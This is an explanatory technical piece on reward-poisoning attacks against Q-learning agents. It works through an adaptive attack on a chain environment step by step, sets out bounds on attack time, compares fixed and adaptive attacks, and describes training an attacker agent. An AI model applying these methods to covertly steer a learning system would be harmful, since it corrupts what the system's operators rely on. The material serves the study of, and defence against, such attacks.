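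The ranking of actions in a state can change only when the learner visits that state, and the attacker can act on every visit. If the attacker keeps applying the greedy step with the same wanted action, then once that action ranks first, it stays first, however much the values in other states change. But the fixed attack has to allow for these changes in advance.

### Leading the learner to the wall

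The greedy step corrects the learner only in the state it is in. Suppose an attacker on the chain uses only this step, to push the learner toward the target action in every state. The learner never explores (ε = 0), starts with an all-zero table and breaks ties by going right. On its first step, it goes right from state 4 into the goal and stores 0.81. Right is the target action in state 4, so the attacker does not change the reward, and every later episode consists of the same single move. The learner never visits states 1, 2 and 3, so their Q-values stay tied at zero and J is infinite.

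A learner that broke ties at random would do little better. It would reach the wall only if it went left on its first visit to each of states 4, 3 and 2, a one-in-eight chance. After its first visit to any of these states, its table favours moving right in that state. A learner with ε = 0.1 eventually reaches the wall through random moves, but the expected time grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

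The attacker therefore needs to make the learner prefer actions that lead to the states the attacker wants it to visit. Zhang and colleagues define the shortest ε-distance from state s to state s′ as the smallest expected number of steps before the learner first reaches s′, given that it favors the best actions for getting there but still explores at rate ε. The policy that achieves this minimum is the navigation policy for s′. The same policy works from every starting state, and the attacker can compute it beforehand from the transition probabilities.

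On the chain, the navigation policy for reaching state 1 is to go left in every state. With ε = 0.1, the learner takes a wrong turn on 5% of steps, so the trip from state 4 to state 1 takes 3.27 steps on average instead of 3. If the learner enters the goal, it restarts from state 4. The trip from state 1 to the goal takes 4.38 steps on average. This is the largest of the shortest ε-distances between any two states on the chain, so it is the ε-diameter, D_ε.

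The attacker handles the target states one at a time. While it works on one, it tries to make the learner follow the target policy in that state and in the target states it has already handled, and the navigation policy everywhere else. For the chain, this gives four temporary policies.

| Target state the attacker is working on | Wanted in state 1 | Wanted in state 2 | Wanted in state 3 | Wanted in state 4 |
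|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | left | left |
| 2 | left | right | left | left |
| 3 | left | right | right | left |
| 4 | left | right | right | right |

Before giving each false reward, the attacker finds the first target state on its list where the learner's Q-table doesn't yet favour the target action. It then applies the greedy step with the temporary policy for that state. When the table favours the target action in every target state, the attacker applies the greedy step with the target policy to keep it that way.

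In the first row, the attacker works against its own goal by temporarily making the learner's table wrong in states 2, 3 and 4. This does not increase J, because J counts each step on which any target state is wrong, and the remaining target state is still unfinished.

### Farthest state first

The attacker ranks the target states by their shortest ε-distance from the starting state and begins with the farthest. If there are several starting states, it averages the distance over them. On the chain, the order is 1, 2, 3, 4.

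Suppose the attack took state 2 before state 1. It would steer the learner to state 2 and teach it to go right there. The learner would then have to go left from state 2 to reach state 1, and the attacker can't encourage that without undoing what it just taught. A learner that never explores would never see state 1, and the attack would fail. At ε = 0.1, the learner would go left from state 2 on only one visit in 20.

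Starting with the farthest state avoids this when moves are deterministic, there is one starting state, and the learner doesn't explore. A shortest path to a near state can't pass through a farther one, since the farther one would then be closer. With random moves or exploration, the learner can stray into a state the attacker has already finished and get delayed there, so the ordering helps but guarantees less. The general bound on J holds for any order.

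The order isn't necessarily the fastest either, and a trained attacker can sometimes halve the time. The best order is hard to find in general. In the teaching study, Zhang and colleagues prove this for a teacher who sets the rewards and also picks which of the possible next states occurs. Finding that teacher's quickest lesson is at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem with distances that depend on direction, which has no known efficient exact method.

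### A full run on the chain

The run below uses the same learner against which the greedy step alone failed. The learner does not explore, starts with an all-zero Q-table and breaks ties to the right. The learning rate is 0.9 and the margin is 0.01. Episodes start in state 4 and last at most 20 steps.

| Step | State | Wanted | Learner's move | Honest value | Change δ | Value stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
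| 1 | 4 | left | right, into the goal | 0.810 | −0.911 | −0.010 |
| 2 | 4 | left | left | −0.090 | +0.100 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 3 | left | right | −0.090 | 0 | −0.090 |
| 4 | 4 | left | left | −0.090 | +0.100 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 3 | left | left | −0.090 | +0.011 | −0.080 |
| 6 | 2 | left | right | −0.155 | 0 | −0.155 |
| 7 | 3 | left | left | −0.098 | +0.020 | −0.080 |
| 8 | 2 | left | left | −0.090 | 0 | −0.090 |
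| 9 | 1 | left | right | −0.163 | 0 | −0.163 |
| 10 | 2 | right | left | −0.099 | −0.073 | −0.165 |
| 11–21 | 1 | left | left, into the wall | varies | 0 to +0.085 | −0.153 or above |
| 22 | 4 | left | left | −0.155 | +0.172 | 0.000 |
| 23 | 3 | right | left | −0.223 | 0 | −0.223 |
| 24 | 2 | right | right | −0.178 | +0.026 | −0.155 |
| 25 | 3 | right | right | −0.099 | 0 | −0.099 |
| 26 | 4 | right | left | −0.170 | 0 | −0.170 |

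The largest change comes on the first step. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 0.9, and the attacker has to subtract slightly more than that to make going right from state 4 look worse than going left. No later change exceeds 0.172, so a limit of 1 is enough for this run. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues also found that their attack needs a limit of 1 on the chain.

On steps 3, 6 and 9, the learner goes right although the attacker wants it to go left. The attacker does nothing, because the environment's penalty of 0.1 per step has already made right look worse than the untried left.

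By step 9, left has the highest Q-value in state 1, and on step 10 the attacker makes right the preferred action in state 2. But step 10 also takes the learner back to state 1, where it now prefers to move left into the wall, as the attacker taught it to. The attacker has to wait for the episode to end, and the eleven bumps into the wall before then are the longest part of the run. If episodes lasted up to 100 steps, the run would take 106 steps instead of 26. A learner with ε = 0.1 could also escape by a random move, after 20 bumps on average.

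At step 22 the learner starts again in state 4, where it still prefers left. It walks to state 3, where the attacker wants right and the honest value for left is already low enough. It then returns to state 4 and moves left one last time, which lowers the value of left below that of right there too. The learner now prefers the target action in all four states.

After that, this learner goes from state 4 straight to the goal in every episode, and the attacker has nothing more to do. An exploring learner would occasionally return to state 1, where the true rewards favour right, and the attacker would have to keep correcting it.

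### The bound on the disagreement count

Zhang and colleagues state a bound for any episodic environment, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, k the number of target states and H the longest an episode can last:

J ≤ k · |S| · |A| · H / (1 − ε) + |A| / (1 − ε) · (|A| / ε)^k · D_ε

The first term accounts for teaching the learner to navigate the environment, and the second for the trips to the target states. The bound holds if the size limit Δ is large enough that it never clips a false reward.

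Both terms contain the factor |A|/(1 − ε), which bounds the number of visits needed to put a wanted action on top in one state. While other actions rank above the wanted one, the learner takes the highest-ranked action with probability at least 1 − ε, and the attacker pushes it below the wanted one. Each such visit leaves one fewer action above the wanted one, and there are at most |A| − 1 to begin with. Visits on which the learner randomly picks an action already below the wanted one don't reduce this number.

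Zhang and colleagues count these visits exactly in their teaching study. In the worst case, when the wanted action starts with the lowest Q-value, the expected number is |A| − 1 for every exploration rate. Random draws waste some visits, but they sometimes pick the wanted action, and the attacker can then raise its Q-value above all the others in one step. These two effects cancel, so the factor 1/(1 − ε) is an artefact of the simpler argument. With two actions, as on the chain, one visit is always enough.

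For the first term, the proof considers each target state separately and bounds the number of episodes in which the learner meets a state where its preferred action isn't yet the wanted one. Each such episode includes at least one visit that counts towards teaching that state, so there are at most |S| · |A|/(1 − ε) of them on average. The proof treats all H steps of each as lost, and multiplying by k covers all the target states. The first episode in the table above, where the learner walks into the goal, is one of these.

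In all other episodes the learner already follows the temporary policy wherever it goes, so it remains to bound the time it takes to reach the target state. For the first target state, this is at most D_ε by definition. On the way to later ones, the learner may have to pass through states where the attacker has already fixed the action, and that action may lead the wrong way. The learner still takes the right action by random draw at least once in |A|/ε visits on average, so, according to the proof, each fixed state makes the trip at most |A|/ε times as long. With i − 1 states fixed, the trip to the i-th takes at most (|A|/ε)^(i − 1) · D_ε steps, and the sum over all k trips is at most (|A|/ε)^k · D_ε. The learner needs to make each trip up to |A|/(1 − ε) times, which gives the second term.

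On the chain with ε = 0.1, |A|/ε is 20, so the bound's second term is 2.22 × 20⁴ × 4.38, or about 1.6 million steps. The attack took about 30 steps in simulation. The bound is too loose to estimate the actual time in this example, and only its growth rate is useful.

### A gap in the proof

The step that gives |A|/ε for each fixed state does not hold in general. The proof compares how long a trip takes when the learner must keep the fixed action in some state with how long it takes when the learner can choose freely there. It uses the same values in both cases for the time remaining after the learner's next action. Those values differ if the learner can return to the state, because the fixed action then applies again in one case but not in the other.

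For example, one action in a state might reach the next target with probability 0.1 and otherwise leave the learner where it is, while the other sends it on a 1,000-step detour back to the same state. At ε = 0.1, a learner that prefers the first action takes about 540 steps to reach the target. If the attacker has made it prefer the second, it takes about 190,000 steps, which is around 350 times as long rather than 20 times.

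A weaker version of the step is easy to prove. Fixing the action changes the probability of each action in that state by a factor of at most |A|/ε. This can lengthen the average time between visits and reduce the chance of leaving for good on each visit, each by up to that factor, so the trip becomes at most (|A|/ε)² times as long. Replacing k by 2k in the exponent therefore repairs the bound for any order of the target states. The repaired bound is still polynomial under the conditions below, but with a higher power.

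### When the bound is polynomial

"Polynomial" here means that J grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states, |S|. This requires the number of target states, k, to be small, because k is in the exponent. If k grows no faster than log |S|, then (|A|/ε)^k is at most a power of |S|. For example, with four actions and ε = 0.1, |A|/ε is 40, and 40^(ln |S|) is about |S|^3.7. The repaired version doubles the exponent to 7.4. Less exploration raises the exponent, because the bound relies on random moves to get the learner past states the attacker has fixed.

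The chain doesn't meet this condition. All its states except the goal are target states, so k grows linearly with |S| and the bound is exponential in the chain's length. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the attack's good performance on long chains in simulation.

The ε-diameter D_ε must also be small. In grid worlds where the learner moves between neighbouring squares and can always go back, a learner that moves entirely at random reaches any given square in O(|S|²) expected steps. Steering can only reduce this time, so D_ε is also O(|S|²). Zhang and colleagues combine this bound with episodes of length O(|S|) to get their polynomial result for grid worlds.

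In other environments, D_ε can be enormous. One example is the "peacock" in the teaching study by Zhang and colleagues. Its neck is a row of states leading to its tail, a fan of further states. In each neck state, only one action can move the learner forward, and every other action traps it in a dead end until the episode ends. A learner with two actions and ε = 0.1 takes its preferred action 95% of the time. Even if it prefers the right action in every neck state, it gets through a neck of 20 states about once in 2.8 tries, and through one of 100 states only about once in 170. If the right action also fails half of the time, a neck of 20 states takes about 2.9 million tries.

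No choice of rewards can speed this up, because rewards affect only what the learner prefers, and in this example its preferences are already right. The study derives a lower bound from this for any teacher or attacker who controls only the rewards. In the worst case, the expected time grows exponentially with D, the number of moves to the state that is hardest to reach. The polynomial bound for the Fast Adaptive Attack is consistent with this, because D_ε in the peacock example also grows exponentially with D.

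In these cases, the teacher spends most of the time moving the learner between states. The study shows that a teacher who could put the learner in any state at will would need at most |S| · (|A| − 1) steps in expectation to teach any policy, whatever the environment.

### A version without the ε in the denominator

The bound for the Fast Adaptive Attack goes to infinity as ε approaches zero, but the run above, with ε = 0, ended after 26 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the bound covering every order of the target states, including orders that prevent a learner that doesn't explore from reaching some of those states.

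The teaching study closes this gap with a method called NavTeach, which also builds a path to one state at a time but uses a map to decide the order. It first draws a tree that connects the initial state to every other state in as few moves as possible. It then teaches a state only after finishing all the states beyond it on the tree. The paths it still needs never run through a finished state, and it has to teach each move along the tree only once.

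Like the greedy step, NavTeach promotes or demotes the action the learner has just taken. In states that are off the current path or already finished, it picks the reward that leaves the Q-value unchanged.

Its bound is of order |S| · |A| · H · (1/(p · q))^D, where q is the probability that the learner takes its preferred action and p is the smallest probability of any possible transition. The exponent no longer depends on the number of target states, only on the length of the path. If moves are deterministic and the learner never explores, the last factor is 1, and the attack can teach any policy in time of order |S| · |A| · H. For the chain with episodes of 20 steps, the exact form of the bound gives 180 steps.

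This means exploration helps protect the learner, contrary to what the first bound suggests. A learner that never explores is the easiest to steer because it always takes the action with the highest value in its Q-table. Neither bound is conclusive for the Fast Adaptive Attack itself, since NavTeach's guarantee relies on a different order and on unlimited rewards.

### A size limit that never binds

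Every result in this section assumes that the attacker can make each change as large as the greedy step requires. Zhang and colleagues define a fourth threshold, Δ₄, above which the limit never reduces a change. They give no formula for it, but on the chain they estimate it at 1 by simulation, more than seven times the 0.132 that is enough for the fixed attack.

The 1/α in the greedy step makes this premise much harder to satisfy when the learning rate shrinks. Suppose the rate is 1/(1 + t)^0.77 at step t, which satisfies the conditions of the theorems on fixed false rewards and on the attacker's limits. To move an entry by 0.1, the attacker needs a change of about 3.5 at step 100 and about 20 at step 1,000, so a limit that is ample at the start of training is soon too small. Since an exploring learner can take arbitrarily long to reach some state, no fixed limit is large enough for every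 possible run. The fixed attack doesn't have this problem, because its false rewards don't depend on α.

Holding a Q-value in place takes much smaller reward changes than moving it, because the attacker only has to cancel the temporal-difference error, and the change this requires does not depend on α. In the run above, each bump after the first two is at most about 0.085, and the figure would be the same at any learning rate. An attacker who is there from the beginning, while α is still large, can put the target policy in place with moderate changes and then maintain it with small ones, whereas one who arrives after the learner has settled needs changes scaled up by the full 1/α to move the Q-values.

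If the limit does bind, the attack slows down but may still succeed. Suppose the learner goes right in state 1, with Q(left) = −0.09, Q(right) = 0.2 and a best value of 0.5 in state 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the greedy step requires a reward change of −3.15. With a limit of 1, the attacker subtracts 1 each time and needs four visits to put right below left, and it may have to bring the learner back to state 1 for each one. The bound on J doesn't cover this case. The simulations avoid it by keeping α at 0.9, which is close to the best case for the attacker.

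### What the attacker has to know

The attack is white-box. The attacker needs the Q-table, the learning rate and the discount factor to compute the honest value, and the transition probabilities to work out the navigation policies and the distances. Unlike in the fixed attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the reward function in advance, because the greedy step uses only the reward the environment has just produced.

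An attacker who only wants to do harm can plan less. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling signal-reflecting surfaces in wireless networks, the attacker also knows the environment and the learning algorithm. When estimated Q-values exceed a threshold, a sign that the learner is doing well, the attacker reverses the sign of the reward or scales it down. This attack is also adaptive, but the attacker has no target policy to teach, so it doesn't need to lead the learner to particular states.

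## How much faster adaptive attacks are, and why

Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract that adaptive attacks can teach the target policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, "whereas non-adaptive attacks require exponential steps". Their simulations show a large gap on the chain, but their theorems don't prove one because they give only an upper bound for each kind of attack. The bound for non-adaptive attacks is exponential because a learner that explores at random can take exponentially long to try every action in every state. But a non-adaptive attack can also change how the learner explores, which makes it much faster on the chain.

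### Covering time on the chain

A fixed attack has no effect on an action until the learner tries it, and the attacker can do nothing more to make that happen sooner. The covering time L measures this delay. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) defines L as the number of steps within which the learner, wherever it starts, has at least a one-half probability of trying every action in every state.

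Suppose a learner on the chain explores with ε = 0.1 and already prefers to go right in states 2, 3 and 4. It goes left on 5% of its steps. From state 4, its other steps take it into the goal and back to state 4, so it needs 20 steps on average to reach state 3.

From state 3 it again goes left on 5% of its steps, but each time it goes right it needs another 20 steps on average to get back. If x is the average time from state 3 to state 2, then x = 1 + 0.95 × (20 + x), so x = 400. Similarly, if y is the average time from state 2 to state 1, then y = 1 + 0.95 × (400 + y), so y = 7,620. The whole trip to the wall takes 20 + 400 + 7,620 = 8,040 steps on average. Each stage takes 20 steps plus 19 times the stage before it, so every further state multiplies the total by about 19.

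Zhang and colleagues don't give this figure. It comes from solving the recursion in their appendix step by step. Their printed solution gives about 442 steps for the same chain, but it must be wrong, because with only two states before the goal it gives 1.2 steps, and a learner that goes left once in 20 steps needs 20. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, because the printed formula also grows 19-fold with each added state.

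The covering time includes more than the trip to the wall, because the learner also has to try both actions in state 1. If it prefers left there, it soon goes right by chance. If it prefers right, bumping into the wall is as hard as reaching a fifth state further left would be, and takes about 145,000 more steps.

### How covering time enters the bound

Because a fixed attack gives the learner an ordinary environment with false rewards, Zhang and colleagues can use a convergence theorem that Even-Dar and Mansour published in 2003. The theorem applies to learning rates of the form 1/(1 + t)^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1. The number of steps that is enough to bring the Q-table close to its final values, with high probability, grows as

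L^(3 + 1/ω) + L^(1/(1 − ω))

With ω just above 1/2, the exponents are about 5 and 2, and the probability that the table is still far from its final values after t steps falls roughly as exp(−√(t/L⁵)). Summing these probabilities over all t gives a disagreement count J of order L⁵. Setting ω near 1/2 is a convenience, and ω = 0.77, which balances the two terms, would lower the exponent from 5 to about 4.35.

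The bound also has a hidden constant that depends on how clearly the false rewards favour the target policy. In Liu and Brunskill's version of the theorem, halving the error allowed in the Q-table multiplies the first term by about 16 when ω is near 1/2. An attacker whose limit is only just above the threshold Δ₃ has a tiny margin, which alone makes the bound very large.

On the chain, L⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁹, but the learner in the simulation needed about 9,430 steps. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) tightens older bounds, like this one, that use covering time. The version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a leading term proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps the learner spends on its rarest combination of state and action. This is much better than a fifth power, but it is still exponential if the rarest combination is exponentially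 rare.

These theorems all give upper bounds on the number of steps an attack needs, and none gives a lower bound for fixed attacks. On the chain, the bounds for both the fixed attack and the Fast Adaptive Attack are exponential. With 12 states, the second term of the Fast Adaptive Attack's bound is above 10¹⁵ steps. The evidence that the Fast Adaptive Attack is faster on the chain therefore comes from the simulations.

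### What the simulations measured

Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times against a learner with ε = 0.1, for 100,000 steps per run. The fixed attack averaged 9,430 steps at Δ = 0.2, about 310 times the Fast Adaptive Attack's average of 30.4 at Δ = 1.

This comparison is between attacks with different limits, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of adaptivity alone. A separate experiment tested both kinds of attack at the same four limits, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, with fixed false rewards found by training a second agent. Raising the limit improved the fixed attacks only a little. With both kinds limited to Δ = 1, the best adaptive attack needed 13 steps, while the fixed attacks remained slow.

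At Δ = 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no better than the fixed ones because the limit is too small for the adaptive attacker to steer the learner. In state 4, it has to turn the learner away from a reward of 0.9, which it can reduce only to 0.8. Once the learner has found the goal, it keeps going right from state 4, and the attacker must wait for random moves to the left, as a fixed attack does.

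The fixed attack's average of 9,430 steps is close to the 8,040 calculated above, but this is partly a coincidence, because the average combines short runs with much longer ones. An all-zero table is optimistic on the chain, since most moves prove to be worth less than zero when first tried, so a learner that happens to go left at the start can reach the wall within a few steps. But if the learner reaches state 1 after learning to go right elsewhere, and goes right there too, the false rewards for Δ = 0.2 make it store 0.9 × (−0.300 + 0.9 × 0.644) = 0.25 for right, while left is still at zero. It now prefers right in state 1, and takes about 152,000 steps on average to return and bump into the wall by chance. Such a run usually reaches the 100,000-step cutoff before the attack succeeds, which limits how much it raises the average.

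With a limit of 1, the same arrival does not delay the attack. The false reward for going right from state 1 is then −1.1, so the learner stores a value of about −0.13. After a single visit to state 1, it prefers left, whichever action it tried. A larger limit therefore removes the second wait, but the learner still has to reach the wall.

Zhang and colleagues compared chains with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, this time with a limit of 2. The time taken by the best fixed attack they found rose in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which they take as a sign of exponential growth. The time taken by the adaptive attacks grew in proportion to the number of states. The table gives the expected time for a right-going learner to reach the wall on these chains, calculated as before.

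| States, including the goal | Expected steps to reach the wall |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 420 |
| 5 | 8,040 |
| 6 | 152,840 |
| 12 | about 7 trillion |

In a run of 100,000 steps, J can't exceed 100,000, so such a run can't measure J for the two longest chains. If J is at least 1 at 3 states, a straight line on a log scale from there to 12 states can rise by a factor of at most 3.6 per state, far less than the 19 in the calculation. The experiment shows that fixed attacks found by training got much slower as the chain grew, while adaptive attacks hardly did. It can't show that the growth is exponential at the rate the covering time implies, and with so few points, a curve that levels off at the cutoff would look much the same as a straight line.

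The comparison is also hard to extend to other learning rates because the simulations use a constant rate of 0.9. With a smaller rate, a fixed attack needs more visits to each state, while the adaptive attacker needs larger reward changes and may reach its limit. The simulations don't show which attack a smaller rate would weaken more.

### Does a fixed attack have to be slow?

Zhang and colleagues support the claim that the covering time can be exponential with an example from Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, known as the combination lock. The learner has to choose the one correct action at each step during the first half of an episode, and any mistake takes it to states that never give a reward. The reward comes only at the end, so a learner that starts with an all-zero table keeps seeing zeros and chooses at random. With A actions and episodes of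 H steps, it opens the lock in about one episode in A^(H/2). For 20 steps, that is one in 1,024 with two actions and one in ten billion with ten. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also gives an example in which ε-greedy exploration needs exponentially many episodes.

The example shows that ε-greedy learning can be slow with the lock's original rewards, but an attacker can replace those rewards. If it subtracts a fixed amount for every wrong action, the learner finds out about each mistake immediately and can learn the combination one step at a time. So not every fixed attack on the lock is slow.

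The same idea works whenever the attacker cares about only one state. Suppose the attacker gives a reward of 0.1 for the target action in that state, 0 in every other state for the action that leads most quickly to the target state, and −1 for all remaining actions. These rewards never change, so the attack is non-adaptive. With a Q-table that starts at zero and γ = 0.9, no Q-value can exceed 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. A penalized action is therefore worth at most −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and its entry falls below zero the first time the learner tries it. The entries for the other actions never fall below zero. After at most one mistake per wrong action in each state, the learner heads for the target state whenever it isn't exploring.

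On the chain, when the attacker's only aim is to make the learner go left in state 1, this attack takes nine steps against a learner that never explores and breaks ties to the right. The attacker must be able to change a reward by up to 1.9, mainly to turn the reward for reaching the goal from 0.9 into −1. The fixed attack that Zhang and colleagues analyse doesn't steer the learner in this way. It leaves the values in all non-target states unchanged, although the attacker is free to steer the learner permanently in those states.

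With several target states, steering can conflict with the target policy, as it does in states 2, 3 and 4 of the full chain problem. An adaptive attacker solves this by changing what it teaches partway through. A fixed attack can't do that, but it can make the learner explore by subtracting a constant from every reward. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as starting from a lower Q-table. Subtracting one is like starting from a higher Q-table, which makes untried actions look better than tried ones, so the learner tries them. According to *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014), in tasks with episodes, subtracting a constant also pushes the learner to end each episode as fast as possible. On the chain, that would send it straight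 to the goal, so the attacker has to penalise the goal.

Two fixed changes are enough on the five-state chain. The attacker subtracts 1.8 from the reward for reaching the goal, which leaves −0.9, and subtracts 2 from the reward for going right in state 1. All other rewards stay at −0.1. The correct values under these rewards, calculated backwards from the goal as before, are as follows.

| State | Value of going left | Value of going right |
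|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.000 | −2.927 |
| 2 | −1.000 | −0.919 |
| 3 | −0.927 | −0.910 |
| 4 | −0.919 | −0.900 |

The target action has the higher value in every state, so the learner converges to the target policy. All the values are negative, so every untried action looks better than it is, and the learner alternates between left and right until its estimates fall.

A hand calculation of the attack assumes a learner with α = 0.9, no random moves, ties broken to the right and episodes of 20 steps. The learner first reaches state 1 on step 8 and goes right from there on step 9. This puts the entry for right at −1.96, while the entry for left can never fall below −1, so left stays ranked above right in state 1. After about 125 steps, the learner also settles on going right from state 4, but it still ranks left above right in state 3 by about 0.001. A learner with ε = 0.1 gets back to state 3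 about once every 20 steps, and two such visits are enough to correct the ranking. The total is around 200 steps, which is more than the Fast Adaptive Attack needs but far fewer than the 9,430 of the simulated fixed attack.

This doesn't show that fixed attacks are fast on long chains. With these rewards, the difference between left and right shrinks by a tenth with every state further from the goal. If the learner stops exploring while it still ranks the actions in some distant state in the wrong order, it will take exponentially long to return there by chance. A proof that every fixed attack needs exponential time on some family of environments would have to rule out designs like this one, and Zhang and colleagues don't offer such a proof. They write that training would find the most efficient fixed attack if the optimization were perfect, but the search is approximate, so the best fixed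 attack it finds can be far from the best possible one.

The gap between adaptive and fixed attacks could still be exponential in some environments. This is most likely where the learner has to act against the target policy to reach a target state, as on the chain, but optimism doesn't carry it far enough.

### How much of the gap comes from ε-greedy exploration

On the chain, a learner with a small ε takes a long time to reach the wall because it almost always follows its current preference, which leads away from the wall. The expected number of steps depends heavily on ε.

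| ε | Expected steps to reach the wall, five-state chain | Growth with each further state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 8 million | about 199-fold |
| 0.1 | 8,040 | about 19-fold |
| 0.2 | 1,020 | about 9-fold |
| 0.5 | 72 | about 3-fold |
| 1 | 12 | roughly with the square of the length |

A learner that moves at random (ε = 1) covers the chain quickly, and its Q-table still converges to the values for the false rewards because Q-learning converges however the actions are chosen. A fixed attack on such a learner takes polynomial time. Liu and Brunskill prove that random exploration covers an environment in polynomial time if the actions leading from one state to another match those leading back and the state graph has no severe bottleneck. They include most grid worlds in this class. Zhang and colleagues' polynomial result for the Fast Adaptive Attack also concerns grid worlds, so in those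 environments fixed and adaptive attacks can differ in speed only because the learner follows its preferences.

In other environments, even a random learner is slow. Liu and Brunskill describe a chain in which one action moves the learner a step to the right and the other returns it to the start. To reach the end of a 20-step chain, a learner that moves at random needs about 2.1 million steps, while one that prefers to go right, with ε = 0.1, needs about 36. Steering therefore helps greatly here, but if the attacker cares only about the end of the chain, a fixed attack can also steer the learner there.

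A learner that explores deliberately doesn't have to wait for lucky random moves. Jin and colleagues study a Q-learner that starts with every entry at the highest possible value, always takes the action with the highest entry, and adds to each reward a bonus that shrinks as it repeats the action. They prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions and episodes of H steps, its total shortfall against the best policy over T steps grows at most as √(H³ · |S| · |A| · T), up to logarithmic factors. This is within a factor of √H of the best possible rate for any learner. In the combination lock, by contrast, an ε-greedy learner with an all-zero table can miss the reward in nearly every episode for exponentially many episodes.

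Since a fixed attack gives the learner an ordinary environment, the guarantee also holds for false rewards, once they are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A fixed attack can therefore make this learner nearly optimal for the false rewards in polynomial time. This doesn't bound J, which requires the learner to rank actions correctly in every target state. On the chain, a learner that starts in state 4 and follows the target policy goes straight to the goal, so the guarantee can hold even if the learner ranks the actions in state 1 incorrectly. If the attacker cares about what the learner does, adaptive attacks have a much smaller advantage over fixed ones with such a learner. Whether this is also true when the attacker cares about J is an open question.

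Starting points matter as much as exploration. If each episode on the chain starts in one of the four non-goal states, chosen at random, a right-going learner with ε = 0.1 reaches state 1 within about 7 steps on average instead of 8,040, because a quarter of its episodes start there. Liu and Brunskill also use starting points to explain why some Atari games are harder than others for ε-greedy learners. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player returns to the starting point after dying. *Pong* and *Enduro* also restart, but from points spread more evenly over the game. Liu and Brunskill's argument for *Pong* relies on a simplified model in which a state is just the angle of the ball.

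The chain with a single starting point next to the goal is therefore close to the worst case for a fixed attack. A recommender system whose new users arrive in many situations might be more like the chain with random starts, but none of these papers tests that.

### A floor for any attacker who controls only rewards

Some environments are slow for every attacker. Zhang and colleagues' teaching study compares four teachers who differ in how much they control besides the rewards. The strongest can make up states, actions and rewards, and can teach any policy in one step per state. On the five-state chain, this takes 4 steps, as it does for a teacher who can place the learner in any state but not choose its actions. The Fast Adaptive Attack needed about 30 steps on the chain, so it spent most of them moving the learner between states.

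The other two teachers must respect the environment's transitions. One of them can pick any next state that has some chance of following the learner's action, however small. The weakest controls only the rewards and has the same power as a reward-poisoning attacker with no size limit. In the notation of the NavTeach bound, with D the number of moves to the state that is hardest to reach, the study proves that this teacher needs, in the worst case, an expected number of steps at least of order

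(|S| − D) · |A| · H · (1/(p · q))^D

The upper bound for the NavTeach method has |S| where the lower bound has |S| − D, so the two nearly match. For a teacher who can choose among the possible next states, the bounds are the same but without p.

The proof uses a variant of the peacock whose neck branches into a tree. In each leaf, the learner initially ranks the target action last, so the teacher needs |A| − 1 visits to each leaf on average, and each visit takes D successful moves in a row. Any size limit can only make the attacker's task harder.

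This lower bound applies to both adaptive and fixed attacks, unlike the exponential bound, which applies only to fixed ones. Adaptive attacks therefore take polynomial time only where a learner that follows the attacker's directions can reach every target state reasonably often.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues find that a teacher who controls only rewards can teach a policy in a number of steps of order |S| · |A| · H if every state is reasonably easy to reach. They estimate that this is better by a factor of H² than the best guarantee for a learner without a teacher, such as the one Jin and colleagues study. The comparison is rough, because the teacher has to produce one exact policy, while the unaided learner only has to come close to the best reward. Still, it suggests that the advantage of choosing rewards adaptively is polynomial when the learner explores well by itself, and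 that the much larger gains occur when it explores badly.

Random exploration also slows the adaptive attacker, as the NavTeach bound implies. The optimistic learner of Jin and colleagues, which belongs to the family the study covers, makes no random moves, so an attacker who reads its Q-table can steer it as easily as a learner with ε = 0. Deliberate exploration therefore makes a learner quicker to mislead with fixed false rewards and doesn't protect it from adaptive ones.

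## Training a second agent to choose the false rewards

An attacker who wants the lowest possible J faces the same kind of problem as the learner, because it makes a choice on every step and each choice affects the situations it meets later. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the attack as a second Markov decision process and train a reinforcement-learning agent to solve it. On the chain with Δ = 1, an agent that started from the Fast Adaptive Attack cut J from about 30 to 13.

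### The attack as a decision process

The attacker's state consists of what it observes in each round, which is the learner's state s, action a, next state s′, true reward r and whole Q-table. Its action is δ. The learner is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker's next state depends on how the learner updates after δ, which action it takes next and how the learner's own environment responds.

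For example, in the 26-step run of the Fast Adaptive Attack on the chain, the first attack state consists of state 4, the action right, the goal as the next state, the reward 0.9 and an all-zero Q-table. The second consists of state 4, the action left, state 3 as the next state, the reward −0.1 and the updated Q-table.

The learner's move and the environment's response are random, but their probabilities depend only on the current attack state and δ, so the attacker gains nothing by remembering earlier steps. This holds for the simulations because α is constant. The attack state would also have to include the step number if α shrank over time, and the time left if episodes had a time limit.

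This process is hard to solve because it has so many states. Even if each of the eight Q-values on the chain is rounded to one of 20 levels, there are about 26 billion possible tables. Zhang and colleagues therefore use TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. One neural network maps the attack state to a δ, and two others estimate the loss that will follow. During training, TD3 adds random noise to each δ and adjusts the first network to choose values with a lower estimated loss.

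### A loss that shows partial progress

J charges the attacker 1 for every step on which any target state is wrong. This gives an agent in training little to learn from, because the charge stays at 1 until the whole table is right. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a hinge loss, which adds up how far each target state is from being right:

loss = sum over target states s of max(0, highest Q-value among unacceptable actions in s − highest Q-value among acceptable actions in s + η)

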